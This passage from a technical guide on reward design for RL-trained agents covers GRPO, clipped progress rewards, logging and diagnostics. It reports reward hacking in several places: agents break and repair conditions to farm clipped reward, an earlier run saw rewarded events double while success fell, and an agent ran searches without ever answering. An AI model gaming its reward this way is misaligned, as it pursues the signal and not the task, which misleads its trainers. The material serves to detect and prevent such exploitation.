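| Step | Φ afterward | Change in Φ | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Repair the damage | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Meet the condition again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
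| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The clip reduces the single large loss to 0.3, but the recovery comes in two steps that each earn 0.3, so a loss followed by a recovery earns a net 0.3. A sales plan would have the same flaw if it charged a salesperson at most $300 for losing a customer and paid up to $300 for each order that brought the customer back.

The clip took effect on only 0.4 to 5.2 percent of turns. To see whether agents learned to exploit it, Chen and colleagues examined 57,600 attempts from three training runs on the housework tasks. In 1.2 to 1.5 percent of the attempts, the agent broke a condition and repaired it. The share of attempts with such a loop was 0.6 to 0.7 percent at the start of training, peaked at 1.6 to 2.3 percent and ended at 1.0 to 1.6 percent. Rewards above the unclipped total made up 1.1 to 1.4 percent of all positive reward, and on average the clip took away slightly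 more reward than it added.

These figures show no steady growth in exploitation, but the runs lasted only 150 rounds. The researchers also didn't annotate successful attempts, so the figures count them as having no loops. Among failed attempts, the loop rate was about 3 percent.

The clip may have done more harm by weakening large, legitimate signals. On the shopping task, a small model succeeded 63.0 percent of the time with the clip, 67.7 percent without it and 65.9 percent with no progress reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the clip weakening the signal from large changes in progress, which occur when the agent opens or abandons a product. The ranking is tentative because they compared these versions on the same 256 tasks they used to choose between them.

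They also wrote a version that carries forward any part of a change left out of the reward, but didn't train with it. In the example, it would give −0.3 for the break and carry forward −0.53, which would cancel the reward for the repair. The total reward for the loop would then be zero, provided the episode lasted long enough for everything carried forward to be applied.

An earlier experiment shows what exploitation can look like in the logs. Its reward function added points for progress but subtracted none for setbacks, much like the reward that kept the grid agents from learning. From the first half of training to the second, rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17 to 14 percent.

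Another useful test behavior is one that makes progress but never finishes. On a question-answering task, one agent received rewards for progress during training but none for committing to an answer. It eventually ran three searches for every question and got none right.

### What to log

During training, four quantities show whether the reward still works as it did in the tests:

- The share of rewards that the clip changes, counted separately for the ceiling, the floor and each kind of event. A low total can be misleading. If a jackpot of 50 occurs once in 1,000 responses, a cap of 1 removes 98 percent of its value but changes only 0.1 percent of rewards.
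- The raw and transformed returns of the same episodes, side by side. The episodes with the largest differences are the ones to read first.
- Each component's share of the spread within groups, averaged over groups that have any spread. A share that is negative or far from the intended weight needs an explanation.
- The number of tied groups, with separate counts for groups where every response succeeded and groups where every response failed.

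Standard logs cover only part of this check. The training library Swift records the average spread of the total reward within groups and the proportion of samples in groups where that spread is zero, but it computes each component's spread only across all responses. A component that varies from prompt to prompt but not within groups would therefore look important in the logs, although it has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

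Counting exact ties also misses near ties. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a model recommends items, and the reward depends on how many people named each one. If only one response in a group includes an item that one person out of 40 named, that response gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, as its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation avoided the problem. The paper describes this amplification of small differences as a worst case, and another model trained normally once the researchers added a control on length.

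*LightningRL* (2026) uses a finer measure, the share of pairs in a group that have almost equal advantages. In the group with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 50, three of the six pairs are almost equal, even though the group's standard deviation is about 25.

The logs should also include an average over many more responses, to compare with the group's mean. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that a group's mean is below the policy's average about half the time, and that a response worse than that average can then get a positive advantage.

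### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a cap has no effect | The group's standard deviation shrinks along with the capped reward | Run a group such as 0, 0, 0, 50 through the code with and without the cap |
| Ordinary successes become rarer after the first jackpots | A jackpot raises the group's mean above them | Compare the signs of their advantages with those from a much larger sample |
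| Poor responses become more common | The group's mean is often too low | Compare group means with an average over many responses |
| The transformed return rises while the raw return falls | The clip favors many small rewards, or a loop of losses and repairs | Compare clipped and unclipped totals for each episode, and read those with the largest excess |
| The KL divergence jumps although rewards barely differ | The program divides by a tiny standard deviation | Plot the size of advantages against group spread, then try a batch-wide divisor |
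| A small bonus takes over when the model fails | Only the bonus varies within failed groups | Make the bonus ten times smaller and see whether the advantages in those groups change |
| One score improves while another gets worse | The first varies more within groups | Compute each component's share, then normalize the components separately |
| Changing a component's weight has little effect | That component is much easier to earn | Pay it only when the response also succeeds at the harder goal |
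| The agent makes progress but doesn't finish | Partial credit is worth nearly as much as success | Score an attempt that stops just before the end |
| Many prompts produce no update | Their groups are tied | Count all-success and all-failure groups separately |
| Reward-model scores rise while judges' ratings fall | The policy exploits errors below the ceiling, or the ceiling moves with the scores | Log the ceiling in raw points, and compare with a fixed reference, as PAR does |
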